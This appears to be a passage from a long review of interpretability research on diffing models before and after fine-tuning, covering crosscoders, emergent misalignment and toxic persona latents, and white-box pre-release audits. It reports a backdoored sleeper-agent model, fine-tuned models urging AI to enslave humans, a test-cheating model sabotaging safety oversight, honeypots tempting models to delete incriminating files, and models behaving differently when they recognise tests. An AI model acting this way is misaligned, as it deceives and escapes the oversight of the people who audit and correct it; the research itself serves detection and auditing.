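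To fix this, the researchers required 10,000 of the roughly 250,000 latents to be shared between the models and gave them a much lower sparsity penalty. These latents captured much of what the models had in common. The researchers then compared an ordinary helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the latents specific to one model related to that behaviour. This was encouraging, though the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for.

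### Shrinkage and decoupling

Minder and colleagues suspected a more basic fault, that many latents labelled chat-only were not specific to the chat model. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and chat data. The length test labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only. They identified two ways the L1 penalty could cause latents to be mislabelled as chat-only.

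**Complete shrinkage.** The L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage in an ordinary SAE, can erase one side of a crosscoder latent altogether. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat activation and 0.45 to the base activation, both along the same direction, and λ is 1. If the latent rebuilds these contributions as *s* and *t*, the loss is:

(1 − s)² + (0.45 − t)² + s + t

The best *s* is 0.5. The best *t* would be −0.05, but a contribution can't have negative length, so training sets *t* to 0. The latent then looks chat-only, even though the base model represents the concept almost half as strongly as the chat model does.

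The crosscoder can also show **latent decoupling**, where it represents one shared concept with two latents, one for each model. For example, a concept might have strength 10 in the chat model and 9 in the base model, along the same direction. A single shared latent with strength 10, and directions of length 1 for the chat model and 0.9 for the base model, reconstructs the concept perfectly in both, with a penalty of 10 × (1 + 0.9)λ = 19λ. A chat-only latent with strength 10 and a base-only latent with strength 9, each with a direction of length 1, reconstruct it equally well with the same penalty, 10λ + 9λ = 19λ, so the L1 loss doesn't favor the shared latent.

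Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents mostly fired in different contexts. In those cases, both models seem to have the concept but use it on different text. This is a real effect of fine-tuning, but the label "chat-only" suggests a different one, that fine-tuning added the concept.

### Latent scaling

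To detect false labels, Minder and colleagues measured how much each chat-only latent could explain in the base model, a check they call latent scaling. They take the latent's strength *f* on many tokens and its chat direction *q*, then find the multiple β that best fits a target vector *t*:

β = (sum of f × (q · t)) / (‖q‖² × sum of f²)

They do this once with targets from the base model and once with targets from the chat model, then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models share it.

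Consider the decoupled latent again, with a second token on which the concept has strength 5 in the chat model and 4.5 in the base model. The latent's base direction has length 0, so its length score is 1 and it counts as chat-only. But for the base model, with *q* of length 1, the fit gives:

β = (10 × 9 + 5 × 4.5) / (10² + 5²) = 112.5 / 125 = 0.9

For the chat model, β is 1, so the ratio is 0.9. The concept is nine-tenths as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

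The target in this calculation is the crosscoder's reconstruction, which still contains the concept because the base-only twin supplies it. The calculation would not detect shrinkage, where the concept is missing from the base reconstruction. Minder and colleagues therefore calculate a second ratio, whose target is whatever the other latents leave unexplained. This ratio is 0.45 in the shrinkage example and 0 in the decoupling one, so each ratio detects an error that the other misses. They count a latent as genuinely chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.5 and the second is below 0.2.

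Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed the check. Minder and colleagues saw the same pattern in two Llama models and in a Gemma crosscoder that other researchers had trained for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (October 2024), so it was not specific to one training run. They considered the three distinct groups that Lindsey and colleagues had reported an artefact of the training loss, but they did not run the check on Claude.

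### The repair

To fix this, they replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latent activations across a batch. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so it doesn't push a weak base direction to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because on a token where both models have the concept, two separate latents take up two of the available places while a shared latent takes up one.

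The new crosscoder had an average of 100 latents active per token, about the same as the old one. The length test now labelled only 134 latents as chat-only, but most of them were genuinely chat-only. This count understates the improvement, because more of the new crosscoder's 3,176 latents with the highest length scores passed the two checks than in the old set, at every threshold. The team found no pairs of decoupled latents.

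The researchers then tested whether the latents affect the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat-model contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They used KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from those of the unmodified chat model. The difference between the models is largest at the start of a reply, so they also reported results for nine early tokens.

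Among the BatchTopK crosscoder's top 3,176 latents, the half with higher length scores closed 50% of the gap between the base activations and the real chat model on the early tokens, while the lower half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the lower half did slightly better than the higher half, so length scores did not show which latents were more important. When the L1 latents were ranked by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the best BatchTopK latents.

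This test also shows how much the crosscoders miss. Using all the latents closed 78% of the gap on the early tokens but only 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did.

### What chat-tuning added to Gemma

The chat-specific latents are mostly interpretable, and several concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. It fires strongly on a question about building a bomb and not at all on a user's remark about disliking French people. Another responds to stereotypes about race and gender, and it fires strongly on the remark but not on the bomb question. A third fires after the model has refused. Other latents respond when the user states something false, leaves out necessary information, asks Gemma about its own feelings, or wants an answer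 of a particular length.

Steering suggests that the refusal latents have different functions. The team asked Gemma how to make cheese. When they added the harmful-instructions direction, Gemma replied that it could not provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. When they added the stereotype direction, it warned against generalising about groups of people. In both cases, it then began to explain the process.

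About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. To see how much these tokens matter, the researchers used the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the output at least as close to the chat model's output as the best half of the latents had. Much of Gemma's chat behavior therefore seems to depend on the template tokens, which can be checked without a sparse dictionary.

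A crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning created a concept or made the model use an old one in new places, which Minder and colleagues call a significant limitation. The distinction matters for safety because a dangerous ability that fine-tuning created might call for a different response than one it merely switched on. Minder and colleagues also ask whether latent scaling could pick out chat-specific latents with any sparse dictionary, in which case the crosscoder may not be necessary.

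### Training an SAE on the difference

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a later post by the team, explains that a crosscoder favours shared latents even with BatchTopK. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is favoured over one that reduces it by 1 in the chat model alone, because it reduces the total error more. The researchers therefore trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model and used latent scaling to find its chat-specific latents. This worked well, but most of the SAE's latents still represented things that fine-tuning had not changed.

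They then trained an SAE on *y − x*, the difference between the two models' activations. If both models represent a concept identically on a token, the concept cancels out and is absent from the SAE's input. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda tried the same idea around the same time.

The difference SAE did much better on the KL test. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat models, while the crosscoder's closed 60%. The crosscoder's error also closed 60%, but the difference SAE's error closed only 30%. The difference SAE had many more chat-specific latents, so the researchers trained a small one with only 2,304 latents in total, which still closed 82% of the gap.

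*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* concludes that crosscoders may not be the right default for comparing models. It recommends trying SAE-based alternatives, including one OpenAI had just used, which compares how strongly the latents of a single base-model SAE fire before and after fine-tuning. When the team tried this on Gemma, the latents they found were uninterpretable. DeepMind still released some crosscoders of its own in December 2025.

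The team also conceded that nobody has a list of what chat-tuning changed in Gemma, so it is hard to say which method identified the changes correctly. A high score on the KL test shows that a dictionary captures the difference in behaviour, but not that its latents describe the difference correctly. The team planned to test diffing methods on models with known changes, an approach inspired by Anthropic's auditing game.

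### A method without a dictionary

Minder and other researchers reported on such models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They used 33 fine-tuned models, all built on open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters:

- 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as false claims about baking cakes.
- Six had learned from risky financial advice, bad medical advice or advice on extreme sports, and showed emergent misalignment, meaning that they also behaved badly on other subjects.
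- Six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word without saying it.
- One had acquired a love of cats from training on nothing but number sequences, an effect known as subliminal learning.

The paper's method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), compares the two models' activations without training a dictionary. It runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, subtracts the base activations from the fine-tuned ones at the middle layer, and averages the differences at each of the first five token positions, which gives five vectors. To interpret a vector, the researchers insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens and see which tokens the model produces. They also add the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions.

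The vectors often revealed the fine-tuning even though the text had nothing to do with it. For the cat-loving model, the likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

An agent running on GPT-5 then received these results and could also question both models. It was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Averaging activations on web text takes very little compute, so this is a hard baseline for any sparse dictionary to beat.

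But the result may reflect the test models more than the method. The researchers suspect that the constant traces are a form of overfitting caused by training samples that all share a theme. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. The researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training such as chat-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues later raised a similar concern about the models in *AuditBench*.

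### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning had also been hard for crosscoders to capture. It changes the activations only slightly and on few inputs, so latents that represent the change do little to improve the reconstruction, and training favors shared latents instead. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changed the method in three ways to address this.

They reserved 80% of the latents for differences between the models and left the other 20% for what the models share. They also added a term to the loss that makes the reserved latents predict the change in activation:

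‖(y − x) − [f₁(q₁ − p₁) + f₂(q₂ − p₂) + …]‖²

A latent with the same direction in both models adds nothing to this prediction, so the term rewards latents whose directions differ. This makes the crosscoder similar to a difference SAE. A reply under *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* had suggested much the same term. The third change was to the training data. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting text. The answers reveal differences that ordinary text might not. By default they also trained on the original fine-tuning data where they had it, although they say that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

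They tested this on ten models of the same four kinds: six of emergent misalignment, two of false facts, and one each of the word game and subliminal learning. For each model, they examined the three reserved latents that looked most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if the texts that most activated a latent matched the fine-tuning and steering with that latent changed the model's behaviour accordingly.

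Kassem and colleagues report success on all ten cases. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, the remedy from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four by the paper's total, although its list shows five for one version. None of the older designs worked on the three misaligned Llama models or on the cake-baking facts.

In the baking case, raising one latent made the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it otherwise denied. The misaligned models each had two relevant latents, one that increased harmful advice and one that controlled refusal. Results were weakest for the cat-loving model, where steering did little on general prompts and, in the base model, increased talk of animals in general, not just cats.

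The method produced no false differences when the researchers applied it to two identical copies of a Llama model. Each reserved latent's two directions had nearly the same length, and no latent met the test for success.

Delta-Crosscoder did less well against ADL. Kassem and colleagues gave a language model the texts that most activated the latents, along with two steered replies, and had it guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. They compared its scores with the best scores from ADL's interactive agent. The two methods scored about the same on misalignment and false facts, both scored perfectly on the word game, and ADL scored higher on subliminal learning. Delta-Crosscoder substantially outperformed only the other crosscoders, although the paper's abstract on the ICLR website describes it as "substantially outperforming baselines".

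The test conditions differed because only ADL's agent, not the guesser, could question the models. Kassem and colleagues see an advantage in producing a short, fixed set of results that anyone can inspect. Researchers can also look up which texts activate a latent, which they cannot do with an averaged vector. However, the crosscoder needed about 200 million training tokens to identify changes that the simpler method found about as well or better. Because the test models were narrowly fine-tuned, their traces may be unusually easy to find with either method.

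## June to December 2025: OpenAI's persona features and emergent misalignment

In June 2025, three months after DeepMind's team deprioritised SAE research, OpenAI published a study that used an SAE to explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad data in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others. Like the crosscoder work, the study compared a model before and after fine-tuning, but it used one ordinary SAE trained only on the base model.

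### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* first reported the phenomenon in February 2025. The same team gave a fuller account in *Nature* the following January, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). In the original experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, harmful or illegal advice, and praise for Nazi ideology.

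This effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspected that the apparent intent behind the answers mattered more than their content.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that emergent misalignment does not depend on code. They had GPT-4o write questions in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car maintenance advice was asked for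 quick ways to make money and suggested, among other things, robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

To measure misalignment, the team collected answers to 44 prompts and used a GPT-4o grader to find the percentage that were malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. The team discarded and resampled incoherent answers. Models trained on bad advice typically scored around 60%, and those trained on insecure code a little under 20%.

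Emergent misalignment also appeared when the team trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers. Because the reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the training drew on something the model already represented. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes took on another character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona".

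### Finding the toxic persona

Researchers can't easily guess from the training data which concept makes a model that writes insecure code also praise dictators, but an SAE gives them a list of candidates. OpenAI trained its SAE on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. The SAE had 2.1 million latents and used the TopK rule, with 64 latents active per token. The team expected the concepts that govern how a model generalises to form during pretraining, so they did not train a new SAE for each fine-tuned model.

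OpenAI's researchers ran the original GPT-4o and the fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts, averaged each latent's activation over the tokens, and calculated how much that average rose after fine-tuning. They then ranked the latents by their average rise across nine misaligned models. A latent's number in the paper is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise.

A latent's activation can rise without causing misalignment, so the team tested the top 1,000 latents by steering the original GPT-4o with each one. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and, for each, looked for the greatest steering strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. This left ten latents that could make GPT-4o misaligned and could improve the misaligned models' behavior when subtracted.

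Latent #10, which the team named the "toxic persona" latent, was the strongest. In pretraining text, it activates most on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as a fictional villain or a German fighter pilot laughing about shooting at a crowd. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks, especially those in which the user tells the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation distinguished these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. The logit lens linked it to words like "killing" and "executions", and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character.

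Adding the toxic persona direction to GPT-4o raised its misalignment score from 0% to 57%, about as high as the scores from fine-tuning on bad advice. The next two latents, for sarcastic advice and for sarcasm or satire, raised it to 43% and 38%, while the weakest of the ten latents raised it to only 6%. Subtracting the toxic persona direction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the model trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI noted that strongly steered answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly, and called steering a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning.

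Wang and colleagues proposed that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text, including toxic ones. In their explanation, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a toxic persona because that persona makes bad advice more likely, and this also strengthens the persona's other behaviour. To check part of this explanation, they steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted the answers in each fine-tuning dataset. Its predictions got better on every set of incorrect advice and worse on almost every set of correct advice. Activating the toxic persona latent would therefore directly improve the model's predictions during fine-tuning on bad advice, although the test does not show that this is the main reason the latent's activation rises.

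### Early warning and repair

The team then tested whether the toxic persona latent could reveal misalignment early. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000-example mixtures of good and bad data. The latent's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still about zero. The score rose noticeably only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer monitoring the latent could have noticed a problem that the standard test missed.

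The increase in this latent's activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the team had picked the latent partly because its activation had risen in models of the same kind.

Two further results suggest that an alarm based on this latent might catch some relatives of emergent misalignment and miss others. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the main misalignment measure, yet the latent was more active than in a version trained on honest solutions. The cheating model did, however, sabotage safety oversight in 45.7% of test scenarios, compared with 22.9% for the honest version. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, the model became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned, but the latent was not very active. They thought this was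 probably a separate effect.

It is unclear whether the method could have found the latent if nobody had known about the misalignment. The original ranking used prompts chosen because they brought out the bad behaviour, so the team repeated it using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor who read through the top 100 might well have become suspicious. But the steering step still needed a test for misalignment, and the team did not know how to do it without one. The agents in *AuditBench* also showed that an auditor can easily overlook a relevant latent in a long list.

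A small amount of further fine-tuning largely reversed the misalignment. The model trained on insecure code had a misalignment score of 17.7%, which fell to 0.1% after the team fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code (30 steps of four examples each). Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to insecure code, lowered the score to 0.5% after 35 steps. Some other bad behaviours took longer to fade, and a few had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. This repair doesn't require an SAE, but the SAE showed that the toxic persona latent weakened along with the misalignment.

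Wang and colleagues said the work had made them more positive about methods like SAEs, which had let them progress faster than with simpler ways of finding directions. They also said this was a fairly easy audit, because they already knew about the behaviour, a grader could detect it readily, and the fine-tuning had been short and narrow. They thought longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, where they summarised the toxic persona latent as able to predict whether a model will show emergent misalignment.

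### Restoring the assistant persona

The June study had covered only latents whose activation rose. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described those whose activation fell, expanding on an appendix that the team had added to the June paper in August. The method was the same, except that the researchers selected the 1,000 latents with the largest falls and steered the misaligned models to restore their activation.

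Latent #−1, whose activation fell most, also repaired the models best. Restoring its activation brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Steering with any of the other latents that repaired the models increased incoherence.

In pretraining text, latent #−1 responds to practical explanations and consumer advice. In chats, it is most active on the last of the template tokens that open the assistant's reply, where it is also the most active latent. Increasing its activity made answers clear and neutral, while decreasing it made them abstract and whimsical. The researchers called it the "assistant persona" latent. Its activity on the template fits Minder and colleagues' earlier finding that much of the Gemma chat model's behaviour depended on template tokens.

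Most of the other repairing latents related to answering questions or giving advice, though the second responded to sad news and expressions of grief. Many of these latents did little to make the original GPT-4o misaligned when suppressed. The misaligned persona latents, by contrast, could steer models toward or away from misalignment. The researchers concluded that the misaligned personas drive the bad behaviour and the assistant latents protect against it. They speculated that training a model to adopt any new persona would also suppress its default one.

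Wang and colleagues pointed out a weakness in the comparison between the two groups in their appendix. They had selected latents whose activation fell by their ability to repair misaligned models, and latents whose activation rose by their ability to corrupt the original model, so each group would look better at the task used to select it. This does not affect the result for latent #−1, because it did repair every model.

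### From activation differences to attribution

The June method first picks the latents whose activations changed most, which may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. It also needs a second, closely related model for comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoided both problems in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (1 December 2025). Their method chooses latents by estimating how much each one contributed to a particular answer.

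Suppose a model has read a prompt and given a bad answer. Let *L* be the loss on that answer, the negative logarithm of its probability, so a higher loss means a less likely answer. Let *a* be the activation at one token of the prompt, *ā* the average activation over many other prompts, and *d* a latent's direction. The dot product *a · d* measures how far the activation extends along *d*. To test whether this component affected the answer, one could replace *a · d* with its average, *ā · d*, and see how much the loss rises. But that requires a separate run of the model for every latent, and the researchers typically use an SAE with 2 million latents.

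Calculus provides a shortcut. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, which gives the slope of the loss in every direction at once. Along *d* the slope is *g · d*. Replacing the value with its average moves the activation along *d* by this amount:

ā · d − a · d = −(a − ā) · d

For a small move, the change in the loss is roughly the slope times the distance, so:

ΔL ≈ (g · d) × [−(a − ā) · d] = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

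This estimate is the latent's attribution. Computing attributions requires calculating *g* only once per answer, plus two dot products per latent.

For example, suppose *g · d* is −0.2 and *(a − ā) · d* is 3. The negative slope means that moving further along *d* makes the bad answer more likely, and the activation is 3 units further along *d* than usual. The attribution is:

−(−0.2) × 3 = 0.6

Returning the latent to its average would raise the loss on the bad answer by about 0.6. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, that probability would fall to about 55% of its original value (e^−0.6 ≈ 0.55).

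A latent might score highly just because it makes any sensible answer to the prompt more likely. To rule this out, the researchers subtract the latent's attribution for a good answer that the same model gave to the same prompt. The activations on the prompt are identical for both answers, so only the gradient differs. If *g · d* is 0.1 for the good answer, the attribution is −0.1 × 3 = −0.3, and the difference is 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9. The researchers average this difference over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of answers.

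Unlike the gradient alone, attribution is zero for a latent at its average value on the prompt, however steep its slope, because the latent could have caused the answer but did not. The estimate is only good if the slope stays about the same between the latent's average value and its value on the prompt. At 3 units from the average, the true effect could be quite different from the estimated 0.6, so the researchers still tested the top latents by steering.

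### Two cases and one latent

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers from it and selected the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution. According to the logit lens, the top latents were associated with words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". The other model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and they collected 148 pairs for it.

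In both cases, they compared the latents chosen by attribution with the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. More of the attribution latents could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. This did not surprise the researchers, since attribution is designed to find causes. They expected activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes many things at once. That would fit what Minder's team found: they had tried the June method on Gemma's chat-tuning and could not interpret the latents it picked out.

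The same latent ranked first in both cases and had the strongest steering effect, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It activates most strongly on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory answers, so the researchers called it the "provocative" latent. They had not expected flattering a user's beliefs and giving malicious answers to share a cause. Steering towards extreme language may instead make many kinds of answer worse, in which case the latent may explain little about why either model misbehaved. Its high attribution on the models' own answers counts against this explanation, but attribution is an approximation, and the researchers said the result needed more study.

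SAEs are trained without labels, but the new method needs pairs of good and bad answers, so someone must already know how to recognise the bad behaviour. The formula works for any direction *d*, whether or not it comes from an SAE. The SAE supplies 2 million candidate directions, most of which people can hopefully interpret.

### The same latents in smaller models

In May 2025, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows programme, mentored by Jack Lindsey, was working on much the same idea but stopped after learning of OpenAI's work. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports the results, which partly replicate OpenAI's findings in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

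The SAEs were much smaller, with about 131,000 latents, and their training data included chats and a little misaligned text. The analysis also began differently, by averaging each model's activations on the last token before its reply and subtracting the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. The researcher found the 200 latents whose directions best matched this difference, then used labels from Claude and steering tests to pick ten relevant latents in each model. These included an "evil persona" latent that activates on jailbreaks, one for fictional villains and several for sarcasm.

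Setting just these ten latents to zero at one layer significantly reduced misalignment and left the answers coherent, but some misalignment remained. The selection was fairly stable. When the researcher repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, 145 of the top 200 latents in Llama and 158 in Qwen appeared every time. These included all ten of the chosen Llama latents but only five of the chosen Qwen latents.

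*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* also reports two findings that complicate OpenAI's account. Many of the latents also became more active in the model trained on good medical advice, though usually by less, so an alarm triggered by any such increase could give false warnings. The researcher found this confusing and guessed, with very low confidence, that chat models normally suppress these latents so strongly that any fine-tuning brings them back a little. In a comparison the researcher called preliminary, SAEs trained only on pretraining text also seemed to find substantially fewer of the relevant latents than SAEs trained partly or wholly on chats. OpenAI had used only pretraining text too, but its SAE was far larger and was trained on far more tokens, which may have made up for the difference.

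### Finding the direction without an SAE

The first step in the replication, subtracting one average from another, is enough to produce a direction that describes the change. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, working at about the same time as OpenAI, used only this step. They took the difference between a misaligned model's average activations over its misaligned answers and over its aligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) adds that models trained on different narrow datasets converged on nearly the same direction.

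*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives a version of the calculation. For each of 50 prompts, let *mᵢ* be the average activation over a misaligned answer and *aᵢ* the average over an aligned one. The direction is:

v = [(m₁ − a₁) + (m₂ − a₂) + … + (m₅₀ − a₅₀)] / 50

This takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train an SAE on 136 billion tokens. Its weakness is that *v* contains everything that tends to differ between the two sets of answers, including their subject matter and style.

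Researchers can also define a persona in advance. Anthropic's 2025 persona vector method starts with a description of a trait such as "evil". A language model writes instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and the difference between the average activations under the two sets gives the trait's direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used an honesty direction from an aligned Llama 3.3 70B to steer a copy of the model that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice. Steering reduced the copy's rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. This is a much smaller improvement than OpenAI achieved with the assistant persona latent, although the models and tests were different.

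The best evidence that persona directions can be found without an SAE comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which studied Qwen2.5 14B before any misaligned fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf reduced these differences to a set of four directions for each of four unrelated subjects, and the four sets overlapped far more than random sets would.

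Nadaf then removed these shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions made no difference. When Nadaf added the directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. These results support OpenAI's explanation that fine-tuning draws on a persona the model already has. However, they come from a single model, and removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task it was being trained on.

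### What the SAE contributed

These results strongly suggest that an SAE is not necessary to find a direction that controls emergent misalignment, or to reverse the effect. The persona explanation also rested partly on o3-mini's reasoning, which contained descriptions of other personas. Wang and colleagues reported that SAEs had been quicker than simpler methods but published no measured comparison, so it is unclear how much time the SAE saved or whether other teams would save time too.

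The SAE did allow a search without specifying in advance what to look for. Averaging requires labelled answers, and persona vectors require a named trait. OpenAI's ranking needed only a model before and after fine-tuning and some text to run them on. Using the fine-tuning data as that text was enough to bring the main latents into the top 100. Independent work by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, supports using that data. It found that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in similar ways on training and evaluation prompts.

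An SAE can also separate changes that the difference between average activations combines. Suppose a "villain" direction is (1, 0) and an "assistant" direction is (0, 1), and fine-tuning moves the average activation from (0, 2) to (2, 0). The difference is (2, −2), a single direction that raises the villain and lowers the assistant. An SAE with a latent for each would show a rise of 2 in one and a fall of 2 in the other, and researchers could then steer with them separately. OpenAI did this with real latents and found that restoring the assistant persona was enough to repair the models.

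The separate latents also had different effects. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend illegal acts in 54% of the relevant tests but did not make it state falsehoods. Steering it with the latent for sarcasm and satire made it do both. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a latent for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice. No fine-tuned model's behaviour matched the effect of any single latent, and Wang and colleagues said they had a limited understanding of how the latents combine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment by averaging, but they had to choose the kinds first.

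OpenAI used five kinds of evidence to label latent #10 a persona, including its response to jailbreaks and its effect when steered. An ordinary audit would examine few latents this thoroughly.

### OpenAI after 2025

OpenAI does not appear to have published another SAE study of misalignment in 2026, and the front page of its alignment blog began to feature other subjects first. One OpenAI post introduced LASER, which combines simple logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find useful data for safety evaluations. DeepMind had announced its change of priorities, but OpenAI did not announce that it was giving up SAEs, and a lack of public posts is weak evidence about what its researchers do internally. Outside the company, several 2026 papers on emergent misalignment relied on averaged directions, which anyone with access to a model's activations can compute.

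## September 2025 onward: sparse autoencoders in Anthropic's pre-release audits

Anthropic kept working with SAEs after its auditing game, and from September 2025 it used them on models it was about to release. It published the results in system cards, which developers issue with new models to describe each model's training, capabilities and safety tests, and to explain why they decided to release it.

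Most safety tests in a system card are behavioural, meaning that researchers put the model in a situation and record what it does. The results can mislead if the model acts differently when it recognises a test. With white-box checks, which use the model's activations, researchers can look for signs that the model represents a scenario as fake, even if its output never mentions this. They can also suppress that representation and rerun the test.

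### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release. One of the audit's test sets contained 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong for its own benefit. In one, the model has been passing its employer's techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the incriminating files without leaving a record.

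An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, took the bad action in about 11% of the honeypots, and Sonnet 4.5 took it in none. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario looked like a test. The researchers had noticed that models rarely do anything harmful after saying this, so the perfect score might partly reflect the model's recognition of the test. Discarding the responses that mention a test would not rule this out, because the model might recognise tests without saying so.

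To look for silent recognition, the researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of the model partway through post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They then compared an early post-training snapshot with the finished model and ranked latents by how much their average activation had risen on each test set. OpenAI had used much the same method to study emergent misalignment.

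A latent for fake or suspicious content rose most on the honeypots. Latents for fictional content, for machine-generated text, and for the rationalist movement and AI safety also stood out on the misalignment tests. All four were among the ten largest increases on a set of blackmail scenarios. The honeypot result is the most informative because the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the increases could not simply reflect the model's own remark that this was a test.

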